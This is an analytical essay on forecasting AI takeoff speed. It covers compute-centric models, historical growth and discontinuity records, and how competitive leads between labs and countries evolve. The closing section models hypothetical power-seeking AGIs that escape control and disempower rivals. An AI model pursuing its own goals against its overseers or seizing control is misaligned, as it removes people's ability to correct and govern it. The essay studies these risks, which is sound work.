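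The model's main weakness is that almost nobody has measured research taste in AI. Lifland said in the interview that there was essentially no public research on how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable. AI Futures Project instead estimated the rate from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks. This estimate is the main reason the new model predicts a slower takeoff than the old one. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available, but he trusts it less on takeoff speed than on when automated coding will arrive. He thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about the parameters.

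The group's experience with its forecast of when superhuman coding would arrive supports him. Improvements to the model changed the group's views more than new evidence did. The old version ignored diminishing returns by assuming that if AI doubled researchers' productivity, software progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. Correcting this mistake, fixing a bug and changing how the model estimated the effect of early AI systems accounted for about two years of a five-year delay in the forecast.

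Lifland credited two outside readers, Peter Johnson and a critic who writes as titotal, with finding some of the errors in the forecast of superhuman coding, and he changed the model in response. But he rejected titotal's broader case against this kind of modelling as too dismissive. The episode supports both positions to some extent, since the equations were wrong in a way that mattered, but critics could find the mistake because the group had written the equations down.

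In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs that developers need before they can use better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Forethought's retraining variation barely reduced their likelihood, but it allowed training runs to become shorter whenever progress sped up. After seeing early results from an unpublished test, Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly taste improves and how much it matters, which tends to make very fast takeoffs more likely.

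A third forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, corrected for missing factors by directly limiting the length of the simulated takeoffs, measured from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. To allow for automated chip production, he capped the length at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These limits affect the fastest and slowest takeoffs most, and for those there is the least evidence behind the model.

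### The models compared

Forethought's 18% probability of ten years of progress in one year has no direct counterpart in the AI Futures Model, which measures the time between milestones. But all three recent models can be used to estimate the probability of a takeoff at least as fast as the median in *Takeoff Forecast*, which takes about a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. Forethought gave a rough estimate of this probability for its own model. The table also uses each model's returns to research to show how long research speed takes to double, relative to the previous doubling, when compute is fixed.

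| Model | Median r or equivalent | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Probability that doublings get shorter | Probability of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff Forecast*, April 2025 | 1.6 to 2.8 | about 0.7 | not given | 50%, by definition |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 58% | about 20% |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 0.79 | 1.2 | 38% | 38% |

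Forethought's probability that research will accelerate itself is higher than the AI Futures Model's, but its probability of a very fast takeoff is about half as high. One likely reason is that Forethought keeps the stock of chips fixed, while in the AI Futures Model it continues to grow and can sustain a takeoff even when feedback from software is too weak to do so alone. In addition, the AI Futures Model's 38% for shorter doublings counts only improvements in taste, whereas Forethought's r covers all improvements in software. Forethought also had to convert its years of progress into someone else's milestones, so its 20% could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

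The choice between these models therefore matters about as much as the choice of numbers within them. A modeller who gives Forethought and the AI Futures Model equal weight would put the probability of such a takeoff at 29%. This average obscures a difference in what drives the takeoff in each model. If chip production stalled, the AI Futures Model's figure would fall, but Forethought's would not, because it does not depend on an increase in chips.

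Speed may also depend on when the takeoff starts. In the AI Futures Model, 35% of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027 have doublings that shorten faster than in the old forecast, compared with 17% of all simulations. The same favourable parameters speed up progress before and after that milestone. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real, and suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast because the world would have far more chips by then. A model that draws the start date and the speed independently includes neither effect.

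Subtracting one published median date from another can also give a misleading estimate of takeoff speed. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for the automated coder at about 2032 and his median for AI that matches top experts at about 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones is only about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails, and the difference between two medians generally doesn't equal the median of the difference.

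All of these probabilities assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Forethought excludes pauses from its scenario, and since August 2026 AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. An estimate of the real-world probability of a fast takeoff also has to account for the chance that developers or governments hold it back. If that chance were one in three, for example, and any such slowdown ruled out superintelligence within a year of the automated coder, the December model's 26% would become 17%.

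## Probabilities from the historical record

The simulations model a takeoff from its component parts, many of which are guesses. Another approach, which forecasters call the outside view, is to look at how often comparable accelerations have happened before. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people forecast more accurately when they add the record of similar cases to what they know about the case at hand. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult.

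### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. Hanson, an economist, used 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything the world produces) going back to 2 million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. He fitted one exponential curve to each period and joined neighbouring curves x and y with the formula

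(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is large, the economy switches abruptly to the faster curve. If *a* is close to 0, the change is very gradual. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
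| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Even at 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow about six-million-fold in a year. Hanson expects that physical limits would end such growth within a few decades at most.

The close agreement between the three figures is misleading. One of the speed-ups starts from brain size rather than economic output, so only two compare one economy with another. The predicted doubling time also depends heavily on the choice of curve. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. In his first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson put it between one month and four years.

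The industrial mode is partly a projection. By Hanson's formula, world product should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010, with the doubling time falling toward 6.3 years. In Roodman's data, world product took 19 years to double after 2000, although De Long's series also counts some quality improvements that Roodman leaves out. The hunting mode depends on an estimate of half a million people in 750,000 BC, but Roodman noticed that the land area and population density in the original source multiply to 9.65 million, more than twice the population in 10,000 BC.

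Hanson's estimates of when the next transition will come are less stable than his estimates of speed. When he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of world product as farming or hunting had, he got 1976 or 1996. He then counted the doublings differently and got 2067 and 2075. In May 2000 he wrote that anyone who took the model seriously would find a dramatic change within a century hard to avoid. By December, he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

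### A rule for two or three cases

Hanson's speed-ups describe a new mode if one arrives, but give no probability that it will. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, can supply one. Suppose an event has happened in s out of n trials, and that every probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand. The probability that it happens in the next trial is then

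(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next trial will succeed as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n past trials. Hunting and farming both gave way to faster modes of economic growth, so s and n are both 2, and the probability that industry will do the same is 3/4. Adding the growth of brains as a third case raises it to 4/5. The rule gives 1/2 with no cases, so most of the 3/4 comes from the rule's starting assumption rather than from history. The estimate also doesn't specify when the transition would happen.

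To get a date, each trial has to be a stretch of history. The table uses Hanson's two economic transitions throughout.

| What counts as one trial | Trials so far | Probability of another transition within a century |
|---|---|---|
| A century since 2 million BC | 20,020 | 0.015% |
| A century since 10,000 BC | 120 | 2.5% |
| A doubling of world product since 2 million BC | 26 | 41% |

The last row assumes five more doublings in the coming century, about the recent pace, and applies the rule to each in turn. The three estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, although they all come from the same two events. Hanson suggests that people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode. This is a reason to prefer the last row, but it relies on a theory about causes, which the outside view was supposed to avoid.

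### Hyperbolic growth with random shocks

Other researchers see one continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted world population, y, to the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic, so y becomes infinite at a finite date. They put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the curve in 1993. In his model, more people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people, while income per person stays near subsistence. His estimates of B were between about 1.0 and 1.2, so each doubling of the population at least doubled its growth rate.

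Roodman applies the equation to world product, Y, and adds decay and chance:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is output that people reinvest in growth. The second term, in which δ is negative, is the steady loss of what they have built or learned. The last term adds random shocks dW, and σ sets their size. Each shock changes the level from which growth continues, so an epidemic that delays one invention also delays whatever would have followed from it. Earlier researchers had added random errors to a fixed curve, which leaves out these lasting effects.

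Roodman fitted the model to 36 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found a B of 0.55, so each doubling of world product raises its growth rate by about 46%. The model can generate thousands of possible futures from the present level of world product, which gives a probability for any future date. In half of these futures, world product reaches infinity by 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the forecast without an infinity, as a 50% probability that world product will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

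The date depends on which data go in:

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BC | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World product since 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

When Roodman used output per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC.

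From the 2019 level of output, the model's probability that growth never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This figure depends entirely on the equation being exactly right. Someone who gives the model 10% weight, and the other 90% to a view in which growth stays ordinary, would put the probability of an explosion by 2047 at about 5%. Replacing 10⁻⁶⁹ with one in a thousand would not change that estimate.

The 36 observations all come from one history, so they are not independent cases. The model's estimate also depends on where the data begin. The probability that growth never explodes is about one in six billion when the data start in 10,000 BC, but 98% when three older data points extend them back to 1 million BC. Roodman points out that nobody would be writing about growth in a world where it had never taken off, so the fact that it took off in ours is little evidence of how likely that was.

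Recent growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts, and the gap has widened since 1960. With data up to 2000, the median predicted date of the explosion was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, so the predicted wait fell by only three years, from 31 to 28, over those 19 years.

The likely reason is that people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people, as it had in Kremer's loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. If money could buy AI workers as good as human ones, more output could again lead to a larger workforce. Roodman's model may therefore be a reasonable guide to growth after such AI exists, but it doesn't estimate when that will be.

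The instability could also lead to collapse. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, the simulated economy collapsed instead of growing explosively.

### The dispute over the data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, tested and rejected the hypothesis that the growth rate was proportional to output (a B of 1) before the twentieth century. He also doubted that the data are good enough to show whether growth was accelerating in the period leading up to the industrial revolution. Roodman's own series, for example, has only a few estimates of income per person before 1500, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population.

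Roodman replied in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to infinity. Growth in episodes doesn't remove the singularity, he argued, because a series of Hanson's modes, each a hundred times faster than the last, would also reach infinity in a finite time. But he accepted that growth may well have come in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. In his paper he had also tested the effect of errors in the oldest figures by scaling them up and down by a factor of about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The result therefore holds up against errors that all run in one direction, but the test doesn't show that the series has the timing of each acceleration right. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the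 record a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, which seems fair.

A newer objection is that productivity may not grow exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by constant amounts. If productivity rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% when it is at 100 but by only 1% when it is at 200. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Hanson's model treats that whole period as one gradual transition, so a forecaster could count either one recent acceleration or three.

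### Sudden jumps in single technologies

A takeoff might instead begin with one breakthrough far ahead of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search by the research group AI Impacts for such jumps in 37 technological trends. The group extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record represented. For example, explosives took a thousand years to become about four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were then more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the explosives before them. Ten events each represented more than a century of progress and were clearly outside the earlier trend.

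Grace reports the frequency of these large jumps in several ways, and each implies a different probability for AI. The probabilities in the last column are simple calculations for one AI trend over ten years, assuming one new record a year.

| Reference class | Frequency of large jumps | Probability for one AI trend in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All trends, by year | 0.1% a year | 1% |
| All trends, by new record | 1.4% per record | 13% |
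| Only trends with at least one large jump, by new record | 4.9% per record | 39% |

These probabilities are all probably too high for an ordinary trend, because AI Impacts chose trends in which people already suspected a jump. Its two AI examples were smooth by comparison. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew wide attention to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of its trend, and the most striking result in computer chess was four years ahead.

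The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. If the growth rate of AI progress is already rising, an exponential baseline will exaggerate jumps in the same way.

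Some jumps come from steady progress that crosses a threshold. Aircraft became gradually faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI could produce a similar jump if it improved steadily at separate research tasks but could not run a whole project until it had mastered the last of them.

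A jump does not always lead to further rapid progress. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. However, in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

The evolution of human intelligence is another possible reference class, but it has only one member. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, because humans differ so much from chimpanzees despite sharing about 95% of their DNA.

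### When the causes change

Yudkowsky thinks historical analogies are the wrong tool. His objection resembles the Lucas critique, the argument that a statistical pattern can fail when the causes behind it change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against forecasts of the effects of government policy. For years, unemployment had been low when inflation was high, but a government could not rely on this pattern to create jobs by raising inflation. Once workers expected higher prices, they would ask for higher wages, and the pattern would disappear.

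In Fermi's reactor, for example, the neutron count rose and then levelled off each time his team pulled the control rod out a little further. Fermi predicted that it would keep climbing after the next pull, because he had calculated what was happening inside the reactor. Someone with only a graph of the earlier counts would have expected it to level off again.

Yudkowsky argues that AI would change the causes of growth in the same way. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use the gains to enlarge their brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic algorithms. An AI could do all three, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in the human record. He attributes the opposite view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. On that view, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their gains,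 and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so replacing brains with chips is no reason to expect a different pattern. A single AI's contribution would still be very small next to that of billions of people.

The Lucas critique damages Roodman's forecast more than Hanson's. Roodman fits one equation to 12,000 years, and the fall in birth rates has already shown that such a pattern can fail when a cause of growth drops out. Hanson's regularity is about the transitions themselves, and the causes of growth changed in both of them. But two transitions can't establish that a third would be similar. The critique also doesn't provide a number, since a pattern that fails could fail in either direction. Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down the returns it expects from reinvested intelligence and say which possibilities history rules out. That requires estimates of r and the other parameters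 that researchers have struggled to measure.

### Fast growth for whom

Growth rates have changed enormously before, so a forecaster who gives almost no chance to another large change needs a reason, such as a physical limit. But the historical methods don't support any particular doubling time, and they mostly concern the whole economy, which could lag well behind AI software.

Hanson's and Roodman's data provide almost no evidence about whether a takeoff would produce a singleton, because total world product is the same whether one company's machines produce the extra output or a million companies share it. A commenter on Garfinkel's paper imagines an automated sector that doubles every year or two and adds about five percentage points to world growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. The data would include those five points but wouldn't show who owned the sector, and ownership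 is much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about.

A direct count doesn't help much either. Neither farming nor industry produced a singleton, and the rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, for zero cases out of two. The rule would have given 50% with no history, so the 25% reflects the rule's starting assumption at least as much as the two cases.

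## How a takeoff changes the gap between competitors

Suppose two companies automate AI research three months apart and then follow the same growth curve. The second company stays three months behind, but the gap in capability between their AIs depends on how much the leader's AI improves in three months. That amount could change a lot during a takeoff.

### The same lead on different curves

If A(t) is the leader's algorithmic efficiency at time t and ℓ is its lead, a rival on the same curve has an efficiency of A(t − ℓ). The ratio between them,

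A(t) / A(t − ℓ)

is the factor by which the leader improved over the last ℓ months. It stays constant if the leader's growth rate is constant, shrinks if the growth rate falls and grows if the growth rate rises.

Under exponential growth at a rate g, the ratio is e^(gℓ) at every date. If g is 1 per year, a three-month lead puts the leader 28% ahead. If r is below 1, progress slows after full automation, and the leader's percentage advantage from the same lead shrinks over time. With λ − β = −0.3 and an initial growth rate of 1 per year, the leader is 22% ahead after one year and 7% ahead after ten.

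If r is above 1, the standard growth equation has a date at which A becomes infinite, and that date is always 1/(g(λ−β)) away. Let s be the time the leader has left, so that g = 1/(s(λ−β)). Since g is also proportional to A^(λ−β), A must be proportional to (1/s)^(1/(λ−β)). The rival has s + ℓ left, and dividing the leader's efficiency by the rival's gives

((s + ℓ)/s)^(1/(λ−β))

The table uses a λ − β of 0.39, the average of Chan and colleagues' estimates.

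| Time left for the leader | Leader's next doubling takes | Ratio with a 1-month lead | Ratio with a 3-month lead | Ratio with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 2.1 | 5.9 | 22 |
| 1 month | 1 week | 5.9 | 35 | 207 |

With equal numbers of chips, an efficiency ratio of 35 means that the leader can run 35 times as many AI researchers as its rival, not that each one is 35 times as clever. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion equates a sixfold gap in efficiency to about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a 35-fold gap to about 23. For comparison, Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

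These ratios are very sensitive to λ. With a more realistic λ of 0.6 and the same r, λ − β is 0.17. If the growth rate at full automation is also the same, the singularity comes 44 months later rather than 19. Eighteen months after full automation, a three-month lead gives a ratio of about 2 instead of 35.

A ceiling on efficiency limits the ratio between the leader's efficiency and a rival's. Suppose efficiency can rise at most a thousandfold after full automation. On the faster curve, the leader reaches this ceiling a little over a month before the singularity would have occurred. At that point it is 22 times as efficient as a rival three months behind. The leader then stops improving, and the rival catches up three months later.

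A minimum generation time also limits the ratio. If each generation takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, a three-month lead allows at most three doublings, so the leader can be at most eight times as efficient as the follower. In the four phases that Ord expects, the gap from a fixed lead would be steady at first, widen as AI takes over the research, stay at its new size, and then close near the ceiling.

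### How large leads are now

Leads among the top models are short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped its index for 352 days after March 2023, and that no later model has led for 100 days. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. But a company can stay ahead by replacing its own top model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI's count also treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the increase is within the margin of error.

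Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The two groups overlap because most Chinese companies release their best models openly. Several organisations have estimated the lag. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks, with results quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). DeepSeek published its own estimate, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

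| Comparison | Source of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, on hacking tasks | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | CAISI | about 8 months |
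| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months |

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from three to eight months. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found a similar trend on public and private benchmarks, but the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a four-month lag on public benchmarks could be closer to eight months. However, people who test open models privately often run them through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse.

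A single release can also give a misleading impression of the gap. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed far faster than expected. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a large gap in hacking ability. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from just one benchmark with 41 tasks. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months on Epoch's index, close to the average since 2023.

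The gap in capability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that the gap may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their next models. If Chinese companies follow the same accelerating curve a fixed number of months later, they will fall further behind in index points. Converting months into points is difficult even now. Epoch AI puts the open-weight gap at both four months and 8 points, but 8 points is also about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

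All these figures compare models that people outside the developer could test. The lead between companies' internal models is the public lead plus the leader's delay before release, minus the rival's delay. If the public lead is four months, and the leader delays release by five months and the rival by one, the internal lead is eight months. Internal models matter more for a takeoff because they do the developer's research.

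### Finishing before a rival begins

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead should be, and none seemed to have a clear answer. One possible standard is a lead longer than the whole takeoff, so that the leader finishes before its nearest rival begins.

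If the takeoff lasts D months, this requires a lead longer than D. The simplest distribution for an uncertain lead is the exponential, in which a rival that hasn't yet begun is equally likely to begin in any given month. With an average lead of m months, the probability that the leader finishes first is

e^(−D/m)

The table's columns roughly match the leads above. Under this distribution, a median lead of seven weeks at the top implies an average of a little over two months. The average open-weight lag is four months, and the average Chinese lag is seven months.

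| Length of takeoff | Average lead of 2 months | Average lead of 4 months | Average lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 47% | 65% |
| 6 months | 5% | 22% | 42% |
| 9 months | 1% | 11% | 28% |
| 18 months | 0.01% | 1% | 8% |

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites forecasts from the AI Futures Model in which the median takeoff, measured from the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 9 to 18 months. If a takeoff takes that long, one American company is very unlikely to finish before another starts. The United States as a whole has a better chance of finishing before China starts, so a forecaster has to say whether the competitors are companies or countries.

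Putting only the average length of the takeoff into the formula can give a probability that is far too low. Suppose the average lead is four months and the takeoff is equally likely to last 3 months or 33. The table gives 1% for the average length of 18 months. But the leader has a 47% chance in the short takeoff and almost none in the long one, so the true probability is about 24%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a very fast takeoff, and simulations differ most on how likely that is.

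The exponential distribution also fits the competition between countries poorly. With an average lead of seven months, it gives a 44% chance of a lead below four months, but the American lead has not been that short since 2023. A forecaster who expected the lead to stay between 4 and 14 months would give the United States a near-certain win in a three-month takeoff and no chance in an 18-month one. The formula also depends on the lead on the day the takeoff starts, which could be quite different from today's.

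Finishing first is neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining control, which depends on what the leader can do with its advantage.

### When rivals are on different curves

Two developers follow the same curve only if they have similar resources and neither learns from the other, but in practice some have many more chips. In the standard equation, the growth rate is proportional to C^λ, where C is compute. In the earlier example, λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and A becomes infinite after five years. If an equally efficient rival automates its research on the same day with half the chips, it grows only 66% as fast at first, and its A becomes infinite after 7.6 years. The leader is 1.5 times as efficient as the rival after one year and 73 times as efficient after four. Because the leader also has twice the chips, it can then run about 150 times as many AI researchers.

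Copying can narrow the gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute would normally give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. Ahmed thinks American defences against distillation and limits on renting chips could together widen the gap to nine months.

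How much copying helps a rival during a takeoff depends on how long the copying takes. A rival that can copy every discovery three months after the leader makes it will never be more than three months behind, even if it has few chips. But that puts it in the same position as a rival on the leader's curve with ℓ = 3, so it could still be 35 times less efficient than the leader a month before the leader's singularity. The gap in capability would stay small only if copying got faster as research did. The leader could slow copying by not releasing its best models, since nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs.

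Theft could close the gap much more suddenly. A rival that steals a finished model catches up on the day it gets the model running. Its progress then depends on its own chips, so a rival with half as many as the leader immediately starts to fall behind again. Researchers who change employers narrow the gap less, because they take ideas with them but not the trained model or the computers, and their knowledge goes out of date more quickly as research speeds up. A simulation can include both by giving each month some probability that the lead shrinks by a certain amount. With frequent leaks, a long takeoff is more likely to end with several developers close together.

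### Developers who choose how fast to go

In the models so far, each developer's speed depends only on its resources. But developers also decide how much to spend on research and how much risk to take, partly in response to each other. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of such choices. Each developer makes a single decision about safety, and the advantage of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety.

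Gan's model converts a lead into a probability of winning. Laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and the laboratory that completes its takeoff at date T wins with a probability of

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all laboratories)

The parameter κ sets how much arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning. If κ is zero, arrival time has no effect, and if it is very large, the first to arrive almost always wins. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by e^0.9, or about 2.46. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals then wins with probability 2.46/(2.46 + 1 + 1), or 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. A three-month lead gives it a 39% chance.

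The 55% rests on assumptions rather than measurement. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then chose the κ that would make this their best strategy. This calculation determines only the product of κ and the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan set that share at one half. If it were a quarter, κ would double and the 55% would become 75%. The 55% is the probability of winning the prize, not of arriving first, because arrival dates in the model aren't random.

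Gan's formula depends only on the lead in months, so a three-month lead gives the same odds of winning in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. Someone who thinks capability decides the contest could instead make each laboratory's odds proportional to its efficiency. On the hyperbolic curve with λ − β = 0.39, a laboratory three months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would then have a 75% chance of winning when it is three months from its singularity, and a 95% chance when it is one month away. The choice between measuring the lead in months and measuring it in capability can therefore matter more than the exact value of κ.

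Competition also changes the length of the takeoff. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months. Two would take about 28 months, and four about 15, because each additional rival gives every laboratory more reason to hurry. If all three had to follow a common rule maximising their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions of the model, not results. Still, a modeller who changes the number of rivals but keeps D fixed will miss this effect.

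A developer can lose its lead by being careful, though perhaps more slowly than it might fear. If a laboratory in Gan's model cuts the share of its compute that it uses for research from 50% to 25%, it finishes only four months later, partly because its stock of chips keeps growing. That delay is still as long as the average lag of open-weight models.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine a lead that rivals can't see. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. They can avoid it by both developing at speed g, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay of L, when the other releases its model. A firm that secretly races at full speed therefore builds a lead of

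L(1 − g)

before its rival can respond. With g = 0.5 and a delay of six months, the hidden lead is worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up with a firm that keeps going at full speed.

When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can cooperate only if the delay is below a certain limit. When the risk is low, cooperation is unstable however short the delay, and when it is high, the firms can cooperate however long the delay. In all three cases, both firms racing is also a possible outcome. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators such as METR monitor their internal models, because this shortens the delay.

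Capability in the model rises at a steady pace for a given speed, so the hidden lead stays the same size after the rival discovers it. If AI were accelerating its own development, a firm would gain a much larger advantage by cheating for six months late in the takeoff than at the start.

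## When a lead becomes lasting dominance

A developer that is ahead still has to turn its lead into control before its rivals can protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between AI systems. They assume that at least one AGI exists that plans strategically and seeks power, and ask how likely a single system is to end up in charge, a question they call the polarity problem.

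### Attack, defence and lag

The simplest version has two AGIs and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. It is the same for both AGIs.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first AGI the second one begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AGI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
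- Defence time (DT) is how long the second needs to put a defence in place.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence, and always fails against one that does. Counting from the start of the first AGI's takeoff, its attack comes after TT + AT. The second AGI's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The attacker therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

and since TT appears on both sides, this reduces to

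AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3, and the second AGI is 15 days behind. Its defence is ready 18 days after the first AGI finishes its takeoff, so the attack fails. With a lag of 60 days, the attack succeeds.

The length of the takeoff does not affect the result, which conflicts with an argument Bostrom made about the shape of a takeoff. Suppose an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival gets to the nine-month point. Bostrom thought this would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model, the gap in capability makes no difference, because a defence works no matter how much more capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini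 and Goldstein accept that the result no longer holds if capability affects the odds of winning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a model of two competing countries, makes capability count. If neither country races, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the front-runner a probability of winning of

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

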